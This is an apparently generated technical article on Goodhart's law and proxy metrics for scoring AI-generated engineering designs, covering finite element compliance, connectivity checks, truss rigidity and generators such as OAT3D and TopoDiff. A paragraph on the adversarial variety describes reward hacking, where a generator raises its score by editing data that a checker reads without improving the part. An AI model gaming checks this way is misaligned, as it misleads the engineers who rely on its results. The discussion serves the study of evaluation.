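# Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law in the evaluation of AI-generated engineering designs

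## How AI-generated designs are scored, and what Goodhart's law predicts

AI systems now generate the shapes of engineering parts and structures, such as brackets, trusses, bridges, wings and computer chip layouts. The designer's *objective* is physical performance, for example carrying a given load without deforming too much. Measuring that performance takes a simulation or a laboratory test, so researchers often score designs by a *proxy*, a quantity they measure instead because it is easier to compute. Examples of proxies are whether the material forms one connected piece and whether the design program runs without an error. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a proxy tends to become a worse guide to the objective once people or algorithms optimize it.

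A design can pass a proxy check and still fail its specification. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) specifies a bracket that may move at most 0.5 mm under a load of 2,000 newtons and 0.8 mm under 3,000 newtons. It may weigh at most 900 grams and must be made of steel or the aluminium alloy 6061. Suppose a language model writes a program for an aluminium arm 120 mm long, 60 mm wide and 12 mm thick, bolted to a wall at one end and loaded at the other. The program runs and produces a single closed solid of the right overall size, weighing about 230 grams. The tip of such an arm moves by FL³/(3EI), where F is the force, L the length, E the stiffness of the material (about 69,000 megapascals for aluminium) and I the width times the cube of the thickness, divided by twelve. Under the smaller load it moves 1.9 mm, almost four times the limit. The highest stress is about 170 megapascals,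 which the alloy in its usual hardened form can withstand without breaking or bending permanently. An arm 20 mm thick would move only 0.42 mm and weigh about 390 grams, well under the weight limit, but both arms would score the same on a check for a single valid solid.

### From specification to formal checks

A design starts from a specification. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) uses a load case, which is a file that lists the space the part may occupy, the regions that stay fixed and the forces that act on it. The task is to reach a safety factor (yield strength divided by the highest stress) between 2 and 5 with as little material as possible. All later stages take this file as given, so none of them will reveal a mistake in it.

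Language models misread design briefs often enough to matter. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) had language models turn 50 written briefs into specifications for topology optimization, which computes where to place a limited amount of material so that a structure performs best under given loads and supports. Thirteen automatic rules then checked for specifications that made no mechanical sense, such as those with a missing force or with supports that let the whole body drift or turn. The specifications that misread the brief passed these rules. For instance, an agent can add a solid mounting pad that nobody requested, which changes the material budget and leads the solver to optimize a different problem from the one in the brief.

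The generator produces geometry from the specification, in recent work often as a short program in CadQuery, a Python library for solid modelling. The output then goes through formal checks, which *PhyCAD* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) runs in a fixed order: the program must execute and yield a valid solid, the solid must have the required features and fall within the stated outer dimensions, and a solid that passes is then simulated to test it against limits on displacement, stress and mass. The early checks are useful because failing one rules a design out. For example, nobody can simulate or manufacture a part whose surface does not close.

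Passing the early checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. On 3,373 tasks, Claude Opus 5, without task-specific training, produced a valid solid 73.8% of the time but met all the requirements together 7.3% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the test was strict: Cui and colleagues set each physical limit only about 10% above the value they had computed for an existing part. But the early checks would miss a gross failure just as easily. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes an L-shaped bracket whose geometry, written by a language model, passed every check on its code, its volume and the labels on its surfaces. Only a simulation that raised the load in forty steps showed where the metal would start to deform permanently, near the bolt hole and the inner corner.

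Rendered images are also a poor proxy for structural performance. Berger and colleagues let one version of their system see simulation results and restricted another to judging rendered images. With simulation, 49 of 83 designs landed in the target range for the safety factor, compared with 6 of 27 without it. Most of the misses in the second group were stronger, and therefore heavier, than necessary, so a poor proxy can waste material as well as compromise safety.

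### Finite element analysis and compliance

The usual simulation is finite element analysis. The software divides the structure into small elements that meet at points called nodes; the division is the mesh. Each element resists deformation like a small spring, with a stiffness that follows from its shape and material. Adding up these contributions gives one large table of numbers, the stiffness matrix K, and the state of the loaded structure is the solution of

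KU = F

where F lists the forces at the nodes and U the unknown displacements. The supports enter as displacements that must equal zero. Once the software has solved for U, it can work out the strain and stress in every element. The example bracket is simple enough to treat as a single spring: its stiffness is 3EI/L³, or about 1,035 newtons per millimetre, and 2,000 divided by 1,035 gives back the 1.9 mm.

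Engineers often condense the result into one number, the compliance:

C = F·U

Compliance is the sum of each force times the displacement where it acts, and lower compliance means a stiffer structure. For the bracket, 2,000 newtons times 1.93 mm is about 3.9 joules. A load that builds up gradually does half this much work, and *SOPTX* (2025) notes that the field's customary definition equals twice the stored strain energy. The factor of two doesn't change which design ranks best.

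The standard problem of topology optimization, which Ferrari and Sigmund (2020), in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*, solve in 99 lines, is to make compliance as small as possible with a limited amount of material:

minimize C(x) = F·U, subject to K(x)U = F, V(x) ≤ f·V₀ and 0 ≤ xₑ ≤ 1

Here xₑ is the density of material in element e, from 0 for empty to 1 for solid, V₀ is the volume of the available space, and f is the volume fraction, the share of that space the design may fill. The stiffness of an element is E_min + xₑᵖ(E₀ − E_min), where E₀ is the stiffness of solid material. With the exponent p at 3, a common choice, a half-dense element has half the material of a solid one but roughly an eighth of the stiffness, which favors designs whose elements are either solid or empty. Empty elements keep a tiny stiffness, E_min, so that the equations remain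 solvable. In Ferrari and Sigmund's tests it is a billionth of the solid value. As a result, when a load rests on material that isn't connected to the supports, the solver can return an enormous displacement instead of an error.

For many purposes, compliance is itself a proxy. Under a single point load, it is proportional to the displacement at that point, so minimizing one minimizes the other. Under several loads, it is a sum of displacements weighted by the loads, so a lightly loaded corner can move a long way without adding much to it. The formula also contains no stress limit or test for buckling, the sudden sideways collapse of a slender member under compression.

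Simulated stresses also depend on the analyst's assumptions. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), the peak stress in an L-shaped bracket fell from 1,651 to 799 megapascals when the mounting was modeled as stiffer. A hand calculation put the bending stress at the bend at 480 megapascals. The peak was at the edge of the fixed region, where an idealized support creates a stress that no real bracket would have. Mesh size matters too. For the bracket in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, a near-maximum stress differed by about 41% between the medium and fine meshes, although the verdict on each requirement stayed the same. This suggests that simulation is more reliable for pass-or-fail checks than for ranking designs by small differences in stress.

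Yang and Wang describe the distinction in computational science between verification, which checks whether the equations were solved correctly, and validation, which compares the model with physical observations to see whether it represents the real problem. Their own solver's acceptance record covers only part of verification, because it does not estimate the error from dividing the structure into elements. A test on a manufactured bracket provides physical observations that include the effects of the bolts, the actual alloy and machining flaws. However, it covers one specimen in one fixture under chosen loads, and does not assess fatigue over years of use unless it lasts long enough. Cui and colleagues and Berger and colleagues both stop at simulation, so the displacement they compute remains a proxy, though a far closer one than whether the shape is a valid solid.

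### Goodhart's law and its four varieties

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a regularity seen in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, arguably earlier. None of these versions gives a mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy, and distinguishes four ways this can happen. Its examples come from policy and teaching, but each variety has a counterpart in structural design.

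In the *regressional* variety, the proxy is the objective plus noise. For example, an engineer might rank a thousand generated brackets by stiffness, using a quick, coarse simulation whose errors are effectively random. The top bracket ranks first partly because it is stiff and partly because the error favoured it, so a finer simulation will on average show it to be less stiff than its score suggested. If the errors vary as much as the true stiffness and both follow a normal distribution, on average half of its apparent advantage over the average bracket comes from error. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless here because the engineer should still pick the top bracket, but expect it to be less stiff than its score suggests.

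The *extremal* variety appears when optimization pushes designs outside the range where the link between proxy and goal was observed. Sometimes the proxy was too simple. A straight line through the deflections of the example arm at 20 mm and 16 mm thickness (0.42 and 0.82 mm) predicts 1.4 mm for an arm 10 mm thick. The beam formula gives 3.3 mm, because deflection grows with the inverse cube of thickness. Minimizing the bracket's weight leads to thin arms, where the line is most wrong. In other cases the physics changes. Compliance is a reasonable guide to the safety of a truss with stocky members. As an optimizer makes the members more slender, they begin to fail by buckling, which the linear compliance calculation does not capture.

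*Causal* Goodhart effects come from acting on the proxy directly. Human-designed brackets with more stiffening ribs may well be stiffer, largely because an engineer who has worked out the loads knows where ribs help. A generator told to add ribs raises the count without the load analysis that made the count informative. Ribs away from the load path, the route by which the force reaches the supports, add mass but little stiffness.

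The *adversarial* variety requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a supplier whose payment depends on the deflection measured at one point can thicken the bracket around that point and use less metal everywhere else. An AI generator may not fit this category, because training reinforces whatever scores well and no motive is needed. The outcome can still look just like the supplier's, and machine learning researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In practice, a score can rise while the part stays the same. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines nine designs that came to pass all their requirements after repeated feedback. In three of them, the main repair was to labels and mass data that the checking software reads. Those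 repairs were legitimate because the physics was already mostly right, but similar changes could raise the score of a design with bad physics if the checker did not verify the data.

### Why the tails of the error matter

The regressional case has a precise form, and the mathematics shows when a proxy merely fades and when it turns harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write

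M = G + ξ

where M is the measured score, G the objective and ξ an error that is independent of G. They keep only the designs whose scores fall in the top fraction α and ask how M and G correlate within that group as α shrinks. If the correlation goes to zero, further optimization is useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. If it turns negative, further optimization does harm, and they call that the strong form.

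The answer depends on how often very large errors occur, that is, on the tail of the distribution of ξ. If the error and the objective are both normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly as α shrinks. It remains useful as long as α is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the objective. For ε = 0.2, this allows selection down to about one design in 270,000. The average objective of the surviving designs keeps rising as selection tightens.

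Now let the errors follow a power law, so that huge ones are rare but not negligible, with a probability density proportional to x^(−β), and let G lie between 0 and 1. A power law has an odd property: if an error is at least x, its expected value exceeds x by x/(β − 2), so the larger the error already is, the larger the expected excess. A design of quality g can pass a high threshold m only with an error of at least m − g. Its expected score, given that it passed, is therefore

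m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

which gets smaller as g gets larger. With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 10, a worthless design that passes has an expected score of 16.7 and a perfect one 16.0. Among the survivors, worse designs score higher. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computed example the average objective climbs at first as selection tightens, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection at all.

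So under independent errors of this kind, over-optimization loses the benefit of selection but leaves the designer no worse off than a random pick would. If the objective also follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the error, the correlation between proxy and objective among top designs tends to 1, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stronger. If instead the error depends on the objective and has its thickest tail where the objective is worst, the expected objective can fall without limit.

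The assumption that a proxy's error is independent of the true objective seems the weakest one for structures. Removing one short link from a truss hardly changes its volume fraction or its resemblance to a reference shape, but may destroy its ability to carry the load. The errors are then largest for the worst designs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang informally discuss such a case, where a long tail of bad outcomes in the objective also appears in the error, and note that their theorems on independent errors no longer apply. Whether an optimizer actually drifts toward broken trusses depends on the proxy and on what the generator tends to produce, so it has to be measured. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves so many dimensions unconstrained. Designing a bracket to written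 limits is a narrower problem, and an engineer can simulate a sample of designs and examine the errors directly.

Optimizing a proxy can do harm even without noise. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model in which several good features compete for limited resources and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximizing the proxy then drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value. In this model, a bracket with a fixed mass budget that is scored only on vertical stiffness will lose whatever metal resisted sideways loads. But Neth stresses that the total value need not fall. In one example with two equally valuable features, starting at 3 and 3 reduces the total from 6 to about 4.25, while starting at 2 and 2 raises it from 4 to the same 4.25. The result depends heavily on the lowest value the neglected feature can take, which engineers can raise by requiring a minimum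 wall thickness or sideways stiffness.

### Reporting, selecting and training

How much of this applies to a score depends on how people use it. The mildest use is reporting, where researchers compute a metric on finished designs and publish it, as with the 73.8% of valid solids from Claude Opus 5. A reader who took that figure for the share of usable parts would overestimate it by a factor of ten on that benchmark. This error can arise without any optimization because the metric measures something other than the objective, and that validity problem carries over to every other use of the metric.

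Selecting designs by score adds optimization pressure on the metric by changing which designs people see, without changing the designs themselves. In best-of-N sampling, a designer generates N designs and keeps the one with the best score, and the pressure grows with N. A published benchmark can become a selection criterion without anyone noticing when a laboratory compares twenty versions of a model and releases the one that scores highest.

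Training goes further because the metric changes the generator, and so the kinds of shapes it produces. Cui and colleagues took a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, that had already learned from example programs, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. Their reward pooled the separate criteria, so progress on one could make up for failure on another. Valid solids rose from 90.1% to 98.4%, but designs that met all the geometric and physical requirements fell from 21.8% to 18.8%. About 24% of the valid solids were fully acceptable before this training and 19% after it, so validity had become a poorer sign of a good part. The drop is modest and comes from a single model, and the pooled reward also contained physical criteria, so it is hard to say why full success fell as validity rose. When Cui and colleagues changed the reward so that a design at a later stage of checking always outranked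 one at an earlier stage, the same starting model reached 98.6% valid solids and 39.5% full success. Training on the early checks did no damage in this case, because progress on them could never outweigh a failure at a later stage.

A Goodhart effect requires selection or training on the proxy, so evidence for one must include a comparison. Measuring both the proxy and the objective on a single set of designs is enough to reveal a validity problem. Showing a Goodhart effect requires a second set, produced by optimizing for the proxy, in which the relationship between proxy and objective is weaker than in the first. Poor performance among optimized designs is not sufficient evidence, because the relationship may have been just as weak before optimization.

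## Connectivity checks and the structures that pass them but cannot carry the load

Checking whether a design's material forms one piece requires only the shape, without forces, supports or stiffness data. Connectivity is therefore one of the easiest structural proxies to compute, and it is a reasonable one because a force cannot cross a gap. Conventional optimizers that minimize compliance seldom need the check. Cool, Aage and Sigmund explain in *A practical review on promoting connectivity in topology optimization* (2025) that an island of material serves no purpose in a stiffness problem, and that islands became a concern when engineers began to optimize for other goals, such as filtering sound. Generators that learn from images of finished designs lack this safeguard, since an image with a one-pixel gap in a strut looks almost the same as one without it.

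### How software counts the pieces

A generator for topology optimization usually returns a grid of densities between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a cut-off above which an element counts as solid. That choice can decide whether the design passes a connectivity check. If a strip of elements with a density of 0.4 bridges two solid regions, the design is one piece at a cut-off of 0.3 but two pieces at 0.5. Neither result reflects the strip's stiffness, which is about 6% that of solid material under the usual cubic rule.

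The next step, component labelling, counts the separate pieces, or components. The software scans the grid for an unlabelled solid element, labels it 1, and spreads that label to its solid neighbours, then to their neighbours, until it can go no further. It then starts again from another unlabelled solid element with the label 2, and so on. Once every solid element has a label, the number of labels equals the number of components.

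The count depends on which elements qualify as neighbours. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, includes this arrangement, with solid elements in black:

```
· · ■ ■ · ·
· · · ■ · ·
■ ■ · · ■ ·
· · · ■ · ·
```

By default, SciPy treats elements as neighbours only if they share a side, and it finds four components here. If corner contact also counts, there are two, because the three pieces on the right touch at their corners. The image-processing library scikit-image (version 0.17.2) counts corner contact by default. Two research groups using default settings could therefore get different counts for the same design. In three dimensions, an element has six neighbours across its faces, 18 if shared edges also count, and 26 if corners do too.

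The stricter rule, which does not count corner contacts as connections, is mechanically better. Two square elements that meet at a corner share only one node, which transmits force but does not resist rotation, so it acts as a hinge. In a manufactured part, the hinge would have no width, or only the sliver the machine happened to leave. Lu and Wei (2026), in *eCNNTO*, class both corner contacts and disconnections as physically defective features, and trace them to an earlier method that predicted each element's density without regard to its neighbours. The extreme case is a checkerboard of alternating solid and empty elements, which is a single component if corner contacts count, but otherwise has as many components as solid elements.

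### Floating material and load discrepancy

Researchers who evaluate generators turn such labels into scores. Mazé and Ahmed, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization*, use two yes-or-no measures. A design has floating material if any of its material is detached from the main structure, and it has a load violation if there is no material at a point where a load acts. Lutheran, Das and Tabarraei (2025), in *Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization*, obtain the floating-material score by component labelling: it is 0 if the grid contains one solid component and 1 if it contains more. For the loads they use a graded measure, the load discrepancy:

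LD = 1 − Σₑ √((xₑFₑˣ)² + (xₑFₑʸ)²)

Here xₑ is the density of element e, and Fₑˣ and Fₑʸ are the horizontal and vertical parts of the force on it. Each of their problems has one load of size 1, so the sum is the density of the loaded element. The load discrepancy is 0 if that element is solid and 1 if it is empty.

The same group made floating material a graded measure too, so that it could also serve as a training signal. In the version that Lutheran, Das and Tabarraei describe in *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026), the calculation starts at the densest element and spreads through shared sides into elements that contain material, one step per pass. This builds up a map H of the material it has reached. The score is

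FM = Σₑ (xₑ − Hₑ)xₑ

summed over every element except the starting one, so any material that the spreading never reaches adds to it. The starting point matters. If the densest element lies in a stray island, the formula treats the main structure as the floating part.

*Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023) proposes a simpler graded measure, the proportion of pixels that are disconnected from the structure. A stray speck then barely worsens a design's score, which seems right. But a one-element gap beside the loaded point also detaches only a few pixels, so it barely worsens the score either, even though it cuts the entire load path.

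None of these formulas includes the supports. A design that forms a single component and has solid material under the load, but touches no support, would get a perfect score on both floating material and load discrepancy.

In published results, connectivity checks both flag designs that are reasonably stiff and pass designs that are too flexible. On Mazé and Ahmed's main test of 1,800 problems, 46.8% of the designs from TopologyGAN, an older generator, had floating material, but only 10.1% had a compliance more than 30% above that of the reference design. At least 36% of its designs therefore had loose material and were still reasonably stiff. Loose pieces are a manufacturing problem, as Mazé and Ahmed treat them, but they were not a structural failure in these designs. Load violation was zero for every generator they tested, so it did not distinguish the models, even on a harder set of problems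 where 24.1% of TopologyGAN's designs exceeded the 30% limit.

The opposite error is more serious. Lutheran and colleagues (2025) compared two generators that differed in how they compressed the designs. The first produced floating material in 58.6% of cases and compliance errors above 30% in 13.4%. The second produced floating material much less often, in 15.0% of cases, but had compliance errors above 30% in 34.4%. At least 19% of the second generator's designs therefore had a large compliance error and no floating material. Some of those errors may come from using the wrong amount of material, since the second generator's volume fraction was off by 14.8% on average, compared with 7.3% for the first.

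Their 2026 results give the measure more support. Among five versions of one model, the two largest had floating-material scores of 44.0% and 43.2%, and large compliance errors in 31.8% and 21.0% of designs. The three smaller versions scored between 14% and 17% on floating material and had large errors in 6% to 11% of designs. The measure therefore separated the two poor versions from the three decent ones. Among those three, however, it did not track large errors, since the version with the most floating material, at 17.2%, had the fewest large errors, at 5.6%.

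### Connected trusses that fold

A truss consists of straight bars that meet at joints. To check its connectivity, software treats the joints as points of a graph and the bars as links, then starts at any joint and follows the bars to test whether they lead to all the others. In the standard model, the joints are pins, so the bars can turn freely about them and carry only tension or compression.

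Four equal bars pinned together in a square pass this check, yet the square folds at the slightest sideways push. Counting shows why. Each joint can move in two directions, so a plane truss with j joints has 2j possible displacements. Three combinations of these move the truss as a whole, namely a shift sideways, a shift upwards and a rotation. Every other combination must change the length of some bar if the truss is to resist it, and each bar can rule out only one of them. A rigid truss therefore needs at least

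2j − 3

bars. For the square that is 5, and it has 4.

The same defect appears in the stiffness matrix. Hold the two bottom joints still, and let u₁ and u₂ be the horizontal displacements of the top left and top right joints, v₁ and v₂ their vertical displacements, and k the stiffness of each bar. For a sideways force F on the top left joint, the equations KU = F become

k(u₁ − u₂) = F
k(u₂ − u₁) = 0
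kv₁ = 0
kv₂ = 0

The top two lines contradict each other, so there is no solution. This happens because the top joints can move sideways together, with u₁ = u₂, without producing any force. A matrix K is called singular if KU = 0 has a solution other than U = 0, and a supported truss with a singular stiffness matrix can move in at least one way that no bar resists. Adding a diagonal bar from the bottom left joint to the top right joint prevents this motion. A sideways force F on the top right joint then moves that joint by 3.83F/k.

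In topology optimization, the tiny stiffness of empty elements keeps the stiffness matrix from being exactly singular, so a design that can fold has an enormous compliance instead. Designs on a density grid also have solid corners where the truss has pins, so a solid square frame without a diagonal stands up. But it resists a sideways force only by bending its members, which provides little stiffness. If the members are 20 times as long as they are thick and the feet are clamped, the pinned square with a diagonal is more than 50 times as stiff as the solid frame without one.

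A truss needs enough bars to be rigid, but having enough does not guarantee rigidity. For example, two squares that share a side have 6 joints, so they need 2 × 6 − 3 = 9 bars. The outline and the shared side account for 7. If the other 2 are both diagonals of the left square, the truss is connected and has exactly the required number of bars, but the right square still folds. The left square has 6 bars and needs only 5 to be rigid, so one is redundant. The right square adds two joints that can each move in two directions, and only three bars to restrain those four displacements. Moving one diagonal to the right square makes the whole truss rigid with the same number of bars and the same amount of material.

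A stricter condition excludes the faulty arrangement. A plane truss with j joints and exactly 2j − 3 bars is rigid for almost all positions of its joints if and only if every group of k ≥ 2 joints has at most 2k − 3 bars within it. The left square violates this because it has 6 bars among 4 joints, where the limit is 5. Hilda Geiringer proved the condition in 1927, and Gerard Laman, after whom it is usually named, proved it in 1970.

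Laman's condition guarantees rigidity for almost all joint positions, but engineering designs can be exceptions because designers like parallel lines and repeated shapes. For example, suppose two identical triangles, one directly above the other, are joined at their matching corners by three parallel bars. This truss has 6 joints and 9 bars and meets Laman's condition, but the upper triangle can swing sideways because all three bars tilt together. Slanting one of the three bars by moving a joint removes the problem. In three dimensions the required number of bars becomes 3j − 6, and the corresponding condition on groups of joints no longer guarantees rigidity. For instance, a truss made of two rigid assemblies that share only two joints can satisfy the count for every group of joints, yet the assemblies can rotate about the line through the shared joints. The reliable test is to build the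 stiffness matrix from the actual geometry and check whether it is singular. A computer does this almost instantly for a truss of a few dozen bars.

Cool and colleagues compare five ways to enforce connectivity during optimization. Three use the structure's stiffness: its compliance under a fixed load, its compliance under its own weight, and its lowest vibration frequencies. A frame that can fold would do badly on these measures if the load or motion involved makes it fold. Of the other two, one uses graph theory and the other uses a virtual temperature. The temperature method originally found enclosed voids by heating the empty elements and insulating the solid ones, so that a void with no route to the outside grows hot. The same idea can track whether solid material is connected, but heat would also flow around the square of four pinned bars, because it needs only a route through the material.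 To carry a load, the structure also needs the forces at every joint to balance.

### Thin necks and slender members

A structure can be connected and rigid, and still be far too flexible. Consider a straight bar in tension whose cross-section shrinks to 2% of its normal area over 5% of its length. Each stretch of the bar lengthens in proportion to its length divided by its area, so compared with a uniform bar the compliance is

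0.95 + 0.05/0.02 = 3.45

times as large. The neck removes only 4.9% of the material. The stress in it is 50 times the stress in the rest of the bar, so a bar that was working at a tenth of its strength would now break. On a plane grid this is a bar 50 elements wide that narrows to a single element, and every version of the connectivity check accepts it, including the one that requires shared sides.

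Low density can have the same effect as a narrow shape. If a band of elements with a density just above 0.3 runs across the full width of the bar, again over 5% of its length, the band has about 2.7% of the stiffness of solid material, which makes the bar's compliance 2.8 times that of the uniform bar. A connectivity check with a cut-off of 0.3 still counts the band as solid.

*Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025) makes a related distinction between separate islands and parts that are weakly attached or broken. Weak attachments are harder to detect automatically, and the paper's method relies on people to label examples of both. A minimum member thickness would catch the neck in this bar, but it could also reject thin members that are adequate because they carry little force.

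Buckling, which a linear compliance calculation also misses, defeats a connectivity check in yet another way. Take an aluminium bar one metre long and 10 mm square, pinned at both ends, under a compressive force of 2,000 newtons. The stress is 20 megapascals, well within what the alloy can withstand, and the linear calculation gives a shortening of 0.29 mm. A pinned bar buckles, however, when the force reaches

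π²EI/L²

where E, I and L have the same meaning as in the formula for the example bracket. For this bar that is about 570 newtons, so it would fold sideways under less than a third of the load. Bracing its midpoint halves the length that can buckle and raises the limit fourfold, to about 2,270 newtons. The brace itself carries almost no force in the linear calculation, so an optimizer that minimizes compliance alone has no reason to include it.

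### Load paths in designs from OAT3D

Some generators produce designs that are connected but too flexible more often than others do. The largest analysis so far is in *OAT3D* (Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, 2026). OAT3D, short for Optimize Any Topology-3D, is a generative model that takes the loads, supports, dimensions of the available space and volume fraction, and returns a three-dimensional grid of densities. It first generates a coarse map of the blocks that contain material, then the densities inside those blocks. Chen and colleagues trained it on 501,865 structures that they computed by conventional topology optimization.

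They tested it on 2,000 problems that they had kept out of the training data. The problems are random and fairly hard. Each began with one to ten loaded regions and three to ten supported regions, the prescribed volume fraction lies between 0.05 and 0.30, and a support may block movement in some directions and not in others. A generated design fails if it meets any of three criteria:

- the finite element equations cannot be solved numerically;
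- its compliance is more than twice that of the reference design;
- its volume fraction exceeds the prescribed value by more than 0.10.

With one attempt per problem, 42.4% of OAT3D's designs failed, almost all of them on compliance.

Chen and colleagues then examined whether the failed designs had a load path. They applied a cut-off to the densities and checked each loaded component separately rather than just counting components, because a correct design can consist of several pieces, each carrying its own load to its own support. A component counts as restrained if its supports resist movement in every direction in which its load acts. For example, a block on a support that stops only vertical movement is restrained under a vertical load but not under a sideways one. They then calculated the share of the applied force that acts on restrained components. They classed the load path as intact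 if that share was at least 90%, partial if it was between 1% and 90%, and incomplete if it was below 1%.

This is a stronger test than connectivity, since it includes both the loads and the supports. Even so, most of the OAT3D designs that failed on compliance had an intact load path: 89.7% at volume fractions from 0.05 to 0.10, 94.7% from 0.10 to 0.20, and 93.7% from 0.20 to 0.30. Designs with an intact load path but more than twice the reference compliance made up 64.4% of all designs generated in the lowest range and 23.2% in the highest.

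The classification does not distinguish thin necks from missing braces or a shortage of material, so it does not show why these designs were so flexible. The higher failure rate at low volume fractions would be consistent with thin members, since there is less material to distribute. The failure rate also rose with the number of loaded regions, from 21.4% of problems with one to 64.7% of those with seven or more. Many of the failed designs may have been fairly close to adequate. When Chen and colleagues took the better of two candidates for each problem and ran 15 steps of conventional optimization on it, the failure rate dropped from 34.8% to 3.35%.

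The same analysis shows the check doing useful work on weaker generators. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran three versions of NITO-3D, an earlier neural network that predicts the density at each point from the positions of the loads and supports. One version learned from NITO-3D's own data, which contain a single point load per problem and mostly higher volume fractions, so most of the test lay outside its experience. The other two learned from the OAT3D data, one with about 23 million parameters and one with 811 million. Combining the three volume-fraction ranges gives these approximate totals for the 2,000 problems:

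| Generator | Designs that failed | Failed on compliance with a partial or incomplete load path | Share of compliance failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITO-3D, original data | 99.5% | 1,790 | 93% |
| NITO-3D, OAT3D data, 23 million parameters | 88.7% | 1,030 | 58% |
| NITO-3D, OAT3D data, 811 million parameters | 87.0% | 880 | 51% |
| OAT3D | 42.4% | 60 | 7% |

A load-path check would have detected nearly all of the weakest generator's compliance failures but about one in fourteen of OAT3D's. The 23-million-parameter version of NITO-3D failed less often at the highest volume fractions than at the lowest, but the check would have missed a larger share of those failures, because 61.1% had an intact load path, compared with 14.8% at the lowest.

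### When the check is informative

Failing a load-path check is strong evidence against a design, because a substantial part of the load is then unsupported. Failing a floating-material check is weaker evidence, since TopologyGAN produced stiff designs that had loose pieces. Loose pieces still matter for manufacture, because they have to be removed or will fall off.

Passing a connectivity check is informative only to the extent that broken load paths are a common cause of failure, and for OAT3D they are not. Even if every successful design had an intact load path, learning that a particular OAT3D design has one would lower its chance of failure only from 42% to about 41%. Under the same assumption, a design from the 811-million-parameter version of NITO-3D that passes would still have a 77% chance of failure, down from 87%. The check is useful for NITO-3D mainly because it could discard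 44% of the designs before anyone simulates them, compared with about 3% for OAT3D.

The decline from 93% to 7% in the table came from OAT3D learning to imitate good structures well enough that broken load paths became rare. The remaining failures were ones the check could never detect. Chen and colleagues did not train the model on a load-path score, so the decline is not a Goodhart effect. After OAT3D generates a design, however, the software fills in solid material at each loaded region. This repair is sensible, but it acts directly on load discrepancy, which researchers use as a proxy. A load-discrepancy score computed afterwards would be close to perfect whatever lay between the loads and the supports.

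Computing time is a weak reason to check only connectivity in designs like these, though it is the usual one. Computing the compliance of an OAT3D design took 1.67 seconds on average on a data-centre GPU, with grids of up to about a million elements.

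## Training a generator to produce connected structures

Many generators for topology optimization are trained to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between their images and reference designs. This measure is poor at detecting broken load paths. Drawing a strut 3 pixels wide and 40 pixels long one pixel too far to the side makes 80 pixels wrong but hardly affects the structure. A one-pixel gap across the same strut may destroy the load path, yet only 3 pixels are wrong. Training therefore penalizes the sideways shift about 27 times as heavily as the gap.

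Squared pixel error also encourages faint material. If a strut is equally likely to run along either of two lines, the prediction with the smallest expected error puts half-dense material on both. Each faint strut has about an eighth of the stiffness of a solid one, and a density cut-off slightly above 0.5 removes both.

Images can become more accurate while connectivity gets worse. Lutheran and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders, networks that compress a design into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Lengthening the list from 64 to 256 numbers cut the squared pixel error to a quarter but raised the share of reconstructions with floating material from 1.4% to 3.0%. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an optimizer designed a tower only to maximize how well its image scored as a match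 to a text. The results contained floating material, and their compliance was orders of magnitude higher than that of a sound design.

*GANTL* (Behzadi and Ilieş, 2021) was an early attempt to make connectivity a training target. As the density cut-off drops from 1 to 0, pieces of material appear and merge, and holes form and fill in. A persistence diagram records the cut-offs at which each piece or hole appears and disappears. The training loss in *GANTL* is the usual pixel error plus the largest mismatch between the diagrams of the generated and reference designs. Further training with this loss reduced the number of disconnected members, for both familiar and unfamiliar supports. The diagrams do not record where a piece or hole is, so the pixel error is still needed to place the struts correctly.

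### How TopoDiff steers its designs

TopoDiff, which Mazé and Ahmed published in 2023, is a diffusion model. During training, software adds random noise to a finished design in many small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To generate a new design, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The network also receives the volume fraction, the loads, and maps of the stress and strain energy that the loads would cause if the whole space were solid. Mazé and Ahmed trained it on 30,000 reference designs, each on a grid of 64 by 64 elements.

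At each step the network predicts an average image μ and a variance Σ, and the software draws the next, slightly cleaner image from the corresponding normal distribution. Mazé and Ahmed trained two more networks to shift that average. The compliance regressor c estimates the compliance of a noisy, unfinished design, and the floating-material classifier p estimates the probability that the design has no floating material. Software can compute the gradient of each estimate, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. The average then moves twice:

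μ ← μ + λ_fm Σ ∇log p(x)

μ ← μ − λ_c Σ ∇c(x)

The first shift favours connected designs and the second favours stiff ones. The constants λ_fm and λ_c set the strength of each.

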